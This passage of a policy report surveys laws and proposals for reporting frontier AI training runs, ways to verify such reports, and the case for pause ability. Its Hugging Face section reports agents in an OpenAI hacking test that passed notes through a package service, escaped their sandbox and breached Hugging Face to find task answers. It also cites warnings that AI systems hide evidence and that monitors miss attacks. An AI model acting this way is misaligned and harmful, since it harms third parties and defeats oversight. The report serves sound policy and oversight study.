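No law in force requires developers to file a form as detailed as the one above. The United States came closest in 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly notices of planned training runs, but the rule never took effect. Lawmakers have since written other duties, many of which begin only when a developer releases a model or something goes wrong.

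### The American rule that never took effect

Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

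Commerce first sent a mandatory survey, on 26 January 2024, to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed to turn this into a standing duty, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The duty would have applied to any American company or person, and to anyone else in the country, carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planning one within six months. It would also have covered anyone acquiring a cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and whose network carried more than 300 gigabits per second.

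Developers would have emailed a short notice on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, listing what they planned for the next six months. Officials would then have sent detailed questions, which developers would have had 30 days to answer. A developer that had filed once and later had nothing to report would have had to confirm that for each of the next seven quarters, so officials could have distinguished having nothing to report from failing to report.

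Under the quarterly schedule, a developer that decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 May would not have had to report it until 15 July, 75 days after training began. By then, a run on 100,000 H100s could have been over for weeks. Requiring developers to send an update whenever their plans changed would have closed this gap and added little work.

Commerce expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one person.

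The department would have kept the answers confidential under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which also gave it the power to demand them. The Act punishes wilful refusal with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run, but executives would presumably take the prison term seriously.

President Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 removed the instruction on which the rule rested, and the department never completed it.

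### Two weeks' notice in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or it becomes known that it will. Because the Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before a large pretraining run, the two weeks will often begin before training does. For example, a company that has reserved chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP can't plausibly claim that it learned only during training that the model would meet the threshold.

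The notice only has to contain information showing that the model meets the threshold, though the developer may add an argument that the model poses no systemic risk. It does not have to cover planned tests, internal use or the conditions for stopping. The Commission can ask for more, since developers must keep technical documentation on matters such as training compute and methods. The Commission also publishes a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets.

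The Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that put a model on the EU market. It is less clear whether it covers models that a company trains and uses only internally, because the duties fall on those who supply models. An authority therefore could not rely on the Act to learn about unreleased models, like the three that METR found at Anthropic.

Article 55 of the Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and the hardware it runs on, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that follows it has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Most large American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

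Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a framework for managing risk, and normally a report on each model by the time they release it. They must also run lighter tests at set points during training, but they don't have to send in the results each time. The Code's deadlines for the first report of an incident depend on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious security breach, including the theft of weights
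- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, restrict it and impose fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

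The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerns other parts of the Act, such as the dates for rules on high-risk uses of AI. The proposal did not change the 10²⁵ threshold or the two-week notice.

### California, New York and South Korea

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

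California's law requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk and, when it releases a new frontier model, a report summarizing its risk assessments and their results. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to tell officials that a report is false.

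Developers send two kinds of report to the state's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the public. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

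New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version passed in 2025 covered developers that spent more than $100 million on compute. The final version follows California's law more closely, and the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million.

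New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which must keep internal-use summaries from unauthorised staff.

New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names the company, its main owners and three people officials can contact. The statement lasts two years unless something material changes. It doesn't list the company's models or training runs.

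Both states define an incident narrowly. In New York, the theft of a frontier model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises catastrophic risk.

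A developer could therefore lose the weights of its best model to a foreign intelligence service and have no duty to report the theft in either state until somebody was hurt. That is a serious flaw because officials can do the most about a theft in the first few days.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows a similar problem. An agent built on OpenAI models broke into the site during an internal test of hacking ability, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A lower compute threshold would not necessarily bring such a breach within the rules, because New York's definition would probably exclude it, whatever the model's size, if nobody was injured and the damage was modest.

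California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, plus $1,000 a day for failing to register. These penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but neither law sets a fine if they don't.

The revenue test creates a larger gap. Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but doesn't sell or release anything. Because it has no revenue, it doesn't have to register, publish a framework or send summaries of internal risks. It also doesn't have to publish a release report, since it hasn't released the model. It would only have to report incidents to the government, and it wouldn't be fined for failing to report them.

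**South Korea's** AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to identify and reduce risks throughout the life of very large AI systems and to have a system for responding to accidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but they don't have to give advance notice of a training run. The decree under the Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is. A company that ignores an order to correct a failure faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), though the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

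California's law has the longest record of the three, at eleven months, but little of it is public. Incident reports are confidential, and the state won't publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028.

Outsiders can check a large developer's conduct against its published framework, and in California the developer can be fined for breaking it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said it had complied. The dispute depended on the wording of the framework, which OpenAI had written.

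### The bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create a federal version of the state laws and add outside auditors. The U.S. House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in the autumn. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines as New York's law, but reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

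Its duties increase with the size of the developer. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives bases size on both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years.

| Tier | Size over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any size, with a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report at release; report incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish a framework; register each year; pay for an annual compliance audit; report internal risks every three months |
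| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Admit a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Lowering the revenue threshold brings in young companies that spend heavily but have little revenue. But a developer must meet both tests to count as large, so the laboratory with $5 billion and no sales would still not be covered. Anthropic's framework would cover it because a developer can qualify through either revenue or research spending.

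The bill covers incidents much better than the state laws do. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control of the model would count as an incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. The bill would also require developers to send the Under Secretary full copies of documents they publish with redactions. In New York, developers keep the redacted passages themselves for five years.

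The licensed verifiers could also learn about a run while it was in progress. They would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and their work would cover internal use as well as release. If a model's new abilities invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to tell the government within seven days. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then order a halt.

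The bill would still not require notice of individual runs. Large developers would have to register before developing a frontier model, but a company would have 90 days to do so after it first qualified. A newcomer that qualified by starting the 87-day run in the sample report could finish training before its registration was due.

The Under Secretary would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. As algorithms improve, a threshold that can only rise will cover less and less of what first worried lawmakers. Congress could also let the Under Secretary lower it, with enough notice for companies to prepare.

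Each violation of the reporting rules would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and every day would count as a separate violation. An incident report filed ten days late could therefore cost $10 million, far more than in either state.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and training details. Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

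The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who has taken steps to begin a training run, so the department could ask for materials during training. But it would first have to know about the run, and the bill sets no deadline for developers to announce one. The bill would also let one government office obtain the weights of every frontier model, which is a much greater security risk than a database of short notices.

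The AI Kill Switch Act would add only incident reports, which companies would send to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

### Whether a federal law would replace the state ones

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. These are the core of the laws in California and New York. The bill doesn't define "new", so a court might leave existing state laws in force, or it might strike down any state requirement that goes beyond the federal duties.

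The sponsors want a single standard. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill for replacing "a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

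That argument is weak for these laws, though it may be true of state AI laws in general. Small businesses don't train models with 10²⁶ FLOP, and New York copied much of California's text. A developer that met the 72-hour deadline everywhere would satisfy both states.

State lawmakers object that Congress would keep them from acting while the technology changes. The bill grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state rules on AI development for three years. Section 9 of the bill as introduced has no end date. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, told the December panel that three years "is a lifetime in AI". His own bill, which had the same 10²⁶ threshold and a 15-day deadline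 for incidents, failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's two lead sponsors, has since changed her position. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would make the federal rules a minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. As of late November she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Representative Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

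A federal minimum would leave courts to decide which law is more protective. California's 15-day deadline is plainly weaker than a 72-hour one, but penalties are harder to compare. New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation is higher than the federal $1 million, though the federal penalty grows every day. Congress could avoid most of these disputes by having courts compare the laws one duty at a time.

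As introduced, the bill would not require notice of a training run. It would also prevent states from requiring notice, because Section 9 covers disclosure to a state about the "training" of a model where it relates to monitoring catastrophic risk. If the bill set a federal minimum instead, a state could try to require notice.

### What the White House Accord asks for

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, and describes the one-page document as not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding".

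The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' commitments. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. All of these people report to an independent committee of the company's own board. The quoted commitments do not include reporting to the government or the public.

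Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no auditor or method, so each company can choose its own. The Accord could still make a later reporting law easier to follow, because companies that keep their promises will already have the test results and audits that officials would ask for. The Accord itself says that turning the commitments into law may make sense.

The administration had earlier issued an executive order asking some companies to give the federal government 30 days to review their frontier models before release, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. That review would give officials time to test a finished model, but it would come too late to affect its training.

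### Which authorities would hear about a run in time

The table compares the rules. Incident deadlines are for ordinary cases, and most of the laws have shorter ones for emergencies.

| Rule and status | Who is covered | Notice of a particular run? | Other reports to government | What is public | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule: proposed 2024, never final | Runs above 10²⁶; clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second | Yes, quarterly, for the next six months | Answers on security and tests | Nothing | $10,000 and a year in prison |
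| EU AI Act: in force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Models above 10²⁵ on the EU market | Yes, within two weeks of knowing it will cross | Serious incidents; under the Code, a report on each model | List of models | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53: in force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶; more duties above $500 million revenue | No | Incidents in 15 days; internal risks every three months | Framework; report at release | $1 million per violation |
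| New York RAISE Act: in force from January 2027 | As in California | No, but large developers register first | Incidents in 72 hours; internal risks every three months | As in California, plus a list of large developers | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act: in force since January 2026 | Systems above 10²⁶ that meet further conditions | No | Results of risk management | Nothing under this duty | About $20,000 |
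| FRONTIER Act: pending | Developers above 10²⁶, in three tiers | No, but large developers register | Incidents in 72 hours; internal risks every three months; verifiers' reports | Framework; report at release; redacted audits | $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act: pending | Systems above 10²⁶ | No | Code, data and weights on request | Nothing from developers | At least $1 million a day |
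| White House Accord: voluntary | Six companies | No | None | Nothing | None |

Only the EU currently requires notice of a particular model before or during its training. The invented run in the sample report illustrates the difference. It starts on 1 March 2027 and ends on 27 May, and the model is used internally from 10 June.

If the developer intends to sell the model in Europe and first knew on 30 January that it would cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission by 13 February. The Commerce rule would have required the company to notify American officials by 15 January, provided it had already planned the run. Under existing laws, the company need not tell California or New York about the model until it summarises the risks of using the model internally. With summaries every three months, that could be as late as September, more than three months after training ended. The public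 would learn of the model at release.

An American official who wanted to pause this run would therefore depend on a leak, a voluntary disclosure or a colleague in Brussels to learn about it. New York could change this without a new statute. Its law allows the new office to consider further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, and a short notice before each large run would be a natural addition. Developers would probably challenge such a requirement in court, and Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would forbid it.

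## Checking that the reports are true and complete

A developer can evade a reporting duty by not reporting a run or by filing an inaccurate report. Officials have to look at chips, electricity and customers to find unreported runs. Checking a report's accuracy requires more access to the company, because someone has to compare the report with the developer's own records.

### Chips and electricity

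An authority could start with a list of who owns the chips, which is feasible because few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique number in a registry, recording every change of owner, and conducting random audits.

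The United States already collects some of this information on exports. Under a November 2026 rule, a supplier can send advanced chips to American companies in Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries without a licence, but must file monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports list the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the computing performance.

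Officials can check chip deliveries against a site's power connection. At New Carlisle's ratio of computing capacity to power, a 20-megawatt site can run about 13,000 H100 chips. If sales records show 40,000 delivered there, either the site has more power than its owner declared or about two thirds of the chips are somewhere else. Malaysia may soon be able to make this comparison. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose both GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

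A registry would miss many chips that companies bought before it existed. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, warned that governments might be unable even to locate some of the hundreds of thousands already sold. Anyone who gathered enough untracked chips could train a model undetected, so officials cannot count on detecting runs below a certain size.

Electricity meter readings put an upper limit on how much computing a site can have done. At the same ratio, a site that draws 50 megawatts for 30 days can perform about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If its operator says that nobody completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP there that month, the readings support the claim. They could not support the same claim about New Carlisle, which could finish a run of that size in four days.

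The meter can't show what the chips were doing, because training and inference use the same machines. A steady load may suggest training, since inference demand rises and falls during the day. But a company can fill the quiet hours with other work, and training by reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, as inference does. Companies also use these chips for work unrelated to AI, such as climate modelling.

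### What compute providers know about their customers

A compute provider knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. At 60% utilisation, near the top of the usual range, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 46 million H100-hours. A customer that bought fewer hours almost certainly didn't complete such a run with that provider, while one that bought far more should have filed a report or have a good explanation for not filing one.

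The same records help officials check a report. The hypothetical run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use 100,000 H100s for 87 days, or about 209 million chip-hours. If the provider had billed the developer for 300 million, officials could ask what the other 91 million were for.

The export rule of November 2026 shows how a government can make data centres find out about their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued it to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they are not allowed to import. A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company covered by the rule. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country on a US list that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

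The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 chips. The chip is twice as fast at 8 bits, which gives the same result, so the measure avoids the ambiguity in the 2023 executive order's threshold for clusters. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier model.

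To comply, a data centre has to find out who owns or controls each customer, directly or through other companies, and where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. It also has to know how much computing power the customer gets, including through intermediaries and across linked sites. BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of these checks. According to National Law Review, if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

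A data centre needs permission to start serving a covered customer above the threshold, even with chips it has already installed. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The Vanguard USA reported that those that don't may face restrictions on future chip exports. This is a serious threat to a business that depends on new chips.

Whether a data centre needs a licence depends on who the customer is and how much computing it gets, not on what the customer computes, except for systems that recommend products or posts. A data centre could therefore comply without knowing whether a customer was training a model. BIS has shown some interest in purpose before, saying in May 2025 that training AI models for Chinese customers could be a warning sign of military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues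 Compliance Guidance*.

The rule also doesn't check an American developer that rents chips in Ohio. A domestic version could require the same information about ownership, plus the number of chip-hours and whether the customer had filed a report. Congress should probably give BIS clear authority first. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that computing services fell outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to expand its powers, which would help a company argue in court that the bureau lacked them.

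A customer may rent from several providers, none of which sees the whole run. An authority that collects all their records can add them up, but only if it can tell that the customers named in them belong to the same company, so the ownership checks would help here too. Belfield suggests that auditors receive regular, anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. The auditors could also send test messages to random chips. If a chip failed to answer in time, it might be busy with an undeclared run.

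These records are much less useful when the developer owns its cluster, because they are then the developer's own account of itself.

### Whistleblowers

A large run is hard to hide from the people who work on it. An engineer may know that the company has left a run out of its reports, that a safeguard described in a report was switched off, or that staff began using a model weeks before the stated date. Some laws already protect employees who report such things. An authority also needs staff who can understand a technical complaint, keep trade secrets safe and act before the run ends.

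Officials can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the reports are true. Employees may stay silent because they fear losing their jobs or company shares, and a company can divide the work so that few people see all of it. Whistleblowers are most useful for telling officials where to send an auditor.

### Evaluators inside the company

METR's review of Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. METR conducted the review from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and records of its spending on AI agents, according to thezvi. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. But Anthropic refused a few requests for data, and METR described its "pipeline of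 information" as "relatively narrow", The Indian Express reported.

METR found that progress had roughly doubled, but only on well-specified tasks, and it would not have been surprised if the true multiplier were 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though this estimate was very uncertain. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast.

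METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. An evaluator with six weeks instead of eleven might have published a different conclusion.

Readers of the public version can't check much of this, including the 80% figure. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The cuts included the analysis of possible obstacles and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. The agreement allowed METR to say only how much access it had, that material was missing, and whether a finding depended on that material.

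A reporting law could reduce this problem by requiring that the authority receive the full version, as the FRONTIER Act would for developers' own redacted documents. Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

The review also shows why inside access makes it easier to find wrong reports than missing ones. METR learned of several unreleased models, including one from 2022, but knew them by codenames that Anthropic had supplied. If Anthropic had left a model out, METR might not have noticed.

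An evaluator could look for unreported runs by accounting for all of a company's chip time. A cluster of 100,000 H100s provides 876 million chip-hours a year. Suppose the company attributes 500 million to reported runs and 250 million to serving customers. The other 126 million would be enough for a run of about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, so the evaluator should ask to see records of the jobs that used them.

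The records need protection, including from the company's own AI agents. METR's *Updates* for October 2026 warn that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should treat the tools that record what these systems do as critical to security.

While this review was still under way, Anthropic gave METR better terms for other work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the company announced the terms on 15 October. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. With continuing access, evaluators could check reports as the company files them. METR's *June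 2026 progress report* (2026) also favours periodic assessments of a whole company over reviews of one model at release.

The arrangement is still voluntary. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, ETV Bharat reported, but it relies on them for access to their models and data. An evaluator that needs a company's permission has some reason not to offend it. A legal right of access would reduce this concern.

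### Matching a model to its training run

Even an evaluator with good access may have to trust the company's account of how it trained a model. Shavit proposed a way to check that account against evidence from the chips. The method could expose a run that the company had hidden or described falsely.

Software built into each chip would briefly pause it at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner would keep the copy. The chip would also calculate a hash of the copy, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, and store the hash where the owner could not alter it. The hash does not reveal the weights, but if the owner later produced different weights, they would not match it.

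The developer would also keep a transcript of each run, consisting of the training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors would test whether training with that data and those settings produces the recorded weights. They would repeat only selected parts of the run, because repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original. A developer that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP but reported 8 × 10²⁵ would then have to fake a transcript that led to the same weights, which Shavit thinks would be very difficult.

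Inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips, at the data centre or at a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, read the stored fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. They would need a complete list of the owner's chips to draw a fair sample, so the method depends on a registry.

The sample can be small if the run is large. Suppose a run used a share r of the owner's chips, and a share g of those chips stored at least one fingerprint of it. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need to examine n chips, where

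n ≥ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − r × g)

If chips record their weights every ten days on average and inspectors come every 30 days, g is about 0.95. To have a 90% chance of catching a run that used 10,000 of an owner's 100,000 chips, the inspectors need to examine only 24 chips. If the run used 1,000 chips, they need to examine 242.

Shavit also estimated how much work it would take to monitor the whole world for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. If there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 of them a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed would rise as companies bought more chips, and would fall to roughly a tenth if the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP.

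Shavit offered this as a design with unsolved problems. Inspectors would need a reliable way to detect false transcripts, preferably without seeing the developer's data or weights. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. The chip's software can't easily distinguish training a model from unrelated scientific work, so some chips would have to be exempt. Inspectors could then rule out prohibited runs only on the chips they monitored. Shavit suggested that governments press owners to bring more of their chips into the system over time.

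## The case for being able to pause, and the objections

An authority that learns of a dangerous training run still needs someone who can stop it. Whether companies and governments should build that ability is separate from whether anyone should use it now, and many people who oppose a pause today want it to exist.

In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Four months earlier, he had signed a letter asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the harms, but they want the government to prepare because their preferred way of slowing development would be impossible without preparation.

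### Why build the means in advance

The ability to stop AI systems looks cheap compared with the harm it might limit. In September, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose developers together spent $500 million a year on tools, staff and drills for stopping such a swarm, and an attack would cost $200 billion. The spending would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of an attack by a quarter of a percentage point. This calculation leaves out the harm from stops that people order by mistake or for bad reasons.

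The ability to pause large training runs must be in place before an emergency, because tracing chips and passing laws can take years. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) set out what a worldwide pause would need: technical limits on chips, records of who owns and uses them, and laws that restrict access. They compare these to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing.

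A company's promise to slow down is also hard to believe if the company can't easily stop. Rivals who have promised to stop together need to see that the others can stop and have stopped. Agreement in principle is easier to get than this evidence. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

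The ability to pause has two uses, which have different requirements. An emergency stop halts one dangerous system within minutes or hours, and mostly requires a company to notice the danger and act. Planned slowing holds back many developers for months or years, and requires them to agree and to check on one another. An incident that supports the case for one may have little bearing on the case for the other.

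### What happened at Hugging Face

The main evidence for an emergency stop is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The models worked as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards its customers' models have.

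Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other approaches. They left notes for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were from the unsolved group. They then used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, where they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

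Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process data for Hugging Face, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

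In late May, well before the breach, an OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging notes through Artifactory. The table shows what stopping on later dates would probably have achieved.

| Date | What OpenAI knew | Probable effect of stopping the test |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were scanning its network and using Artifactory as a message board. Responders advised that the test need not stop. | No intrusion two weeks later |
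| 5 July | Someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline and made repairs, then resumed testing on 7 July. | No intrusion, if the test had stayed off |
| 8 to 13 July | Its monitoring had not revealed that agents were on the internet and attacking Hugging Face. | A shorter attack |
| 20 July | Its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. It stopped the test. | Too late for Hugging Face, but an end to a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems |

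### Would shutting down a data centre have helped?

Cutting the power to OpenAI's cluster would probably have ended the attack, because the agents depended on models that OpenAI was running. A program they had planted at Hugging Face checked for new instructions every five seconds, but would have found none. Ending the test would have had the same effect without stopping everything else on the cluster.

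A government order would have been even less likely to arrive in time. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the breach until a week after the intrusion, and officials in Washington would have had to learn of the connection from OpenAI. The incident is therefore weak evidence for a power to shut down data centres, but much better evidence that companies need fast, narrow stops and clear rules for using them.

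OpenAI was slow even after it decided to act. It didn't report until 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It stopped training the model and its derivatives on 25 July, and on 29 July it found another version still running. OpenAI doesn't have a reliable emergency stop if it needs nine days to find every running copy of its models.

OpenAI has since begun building tools to halt tests by type, agent or task. Staff are now also expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe warning about it is a false alarm. Under that rule, staff should have paused the activity after the June warning, because responders had already traced the scanning to the agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

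However, an emergency stop is useless against an attack that nobody notices, and monitoring does not catch everything. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, reported for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. In ten trials, half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time.

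### Objections to an emergency stop

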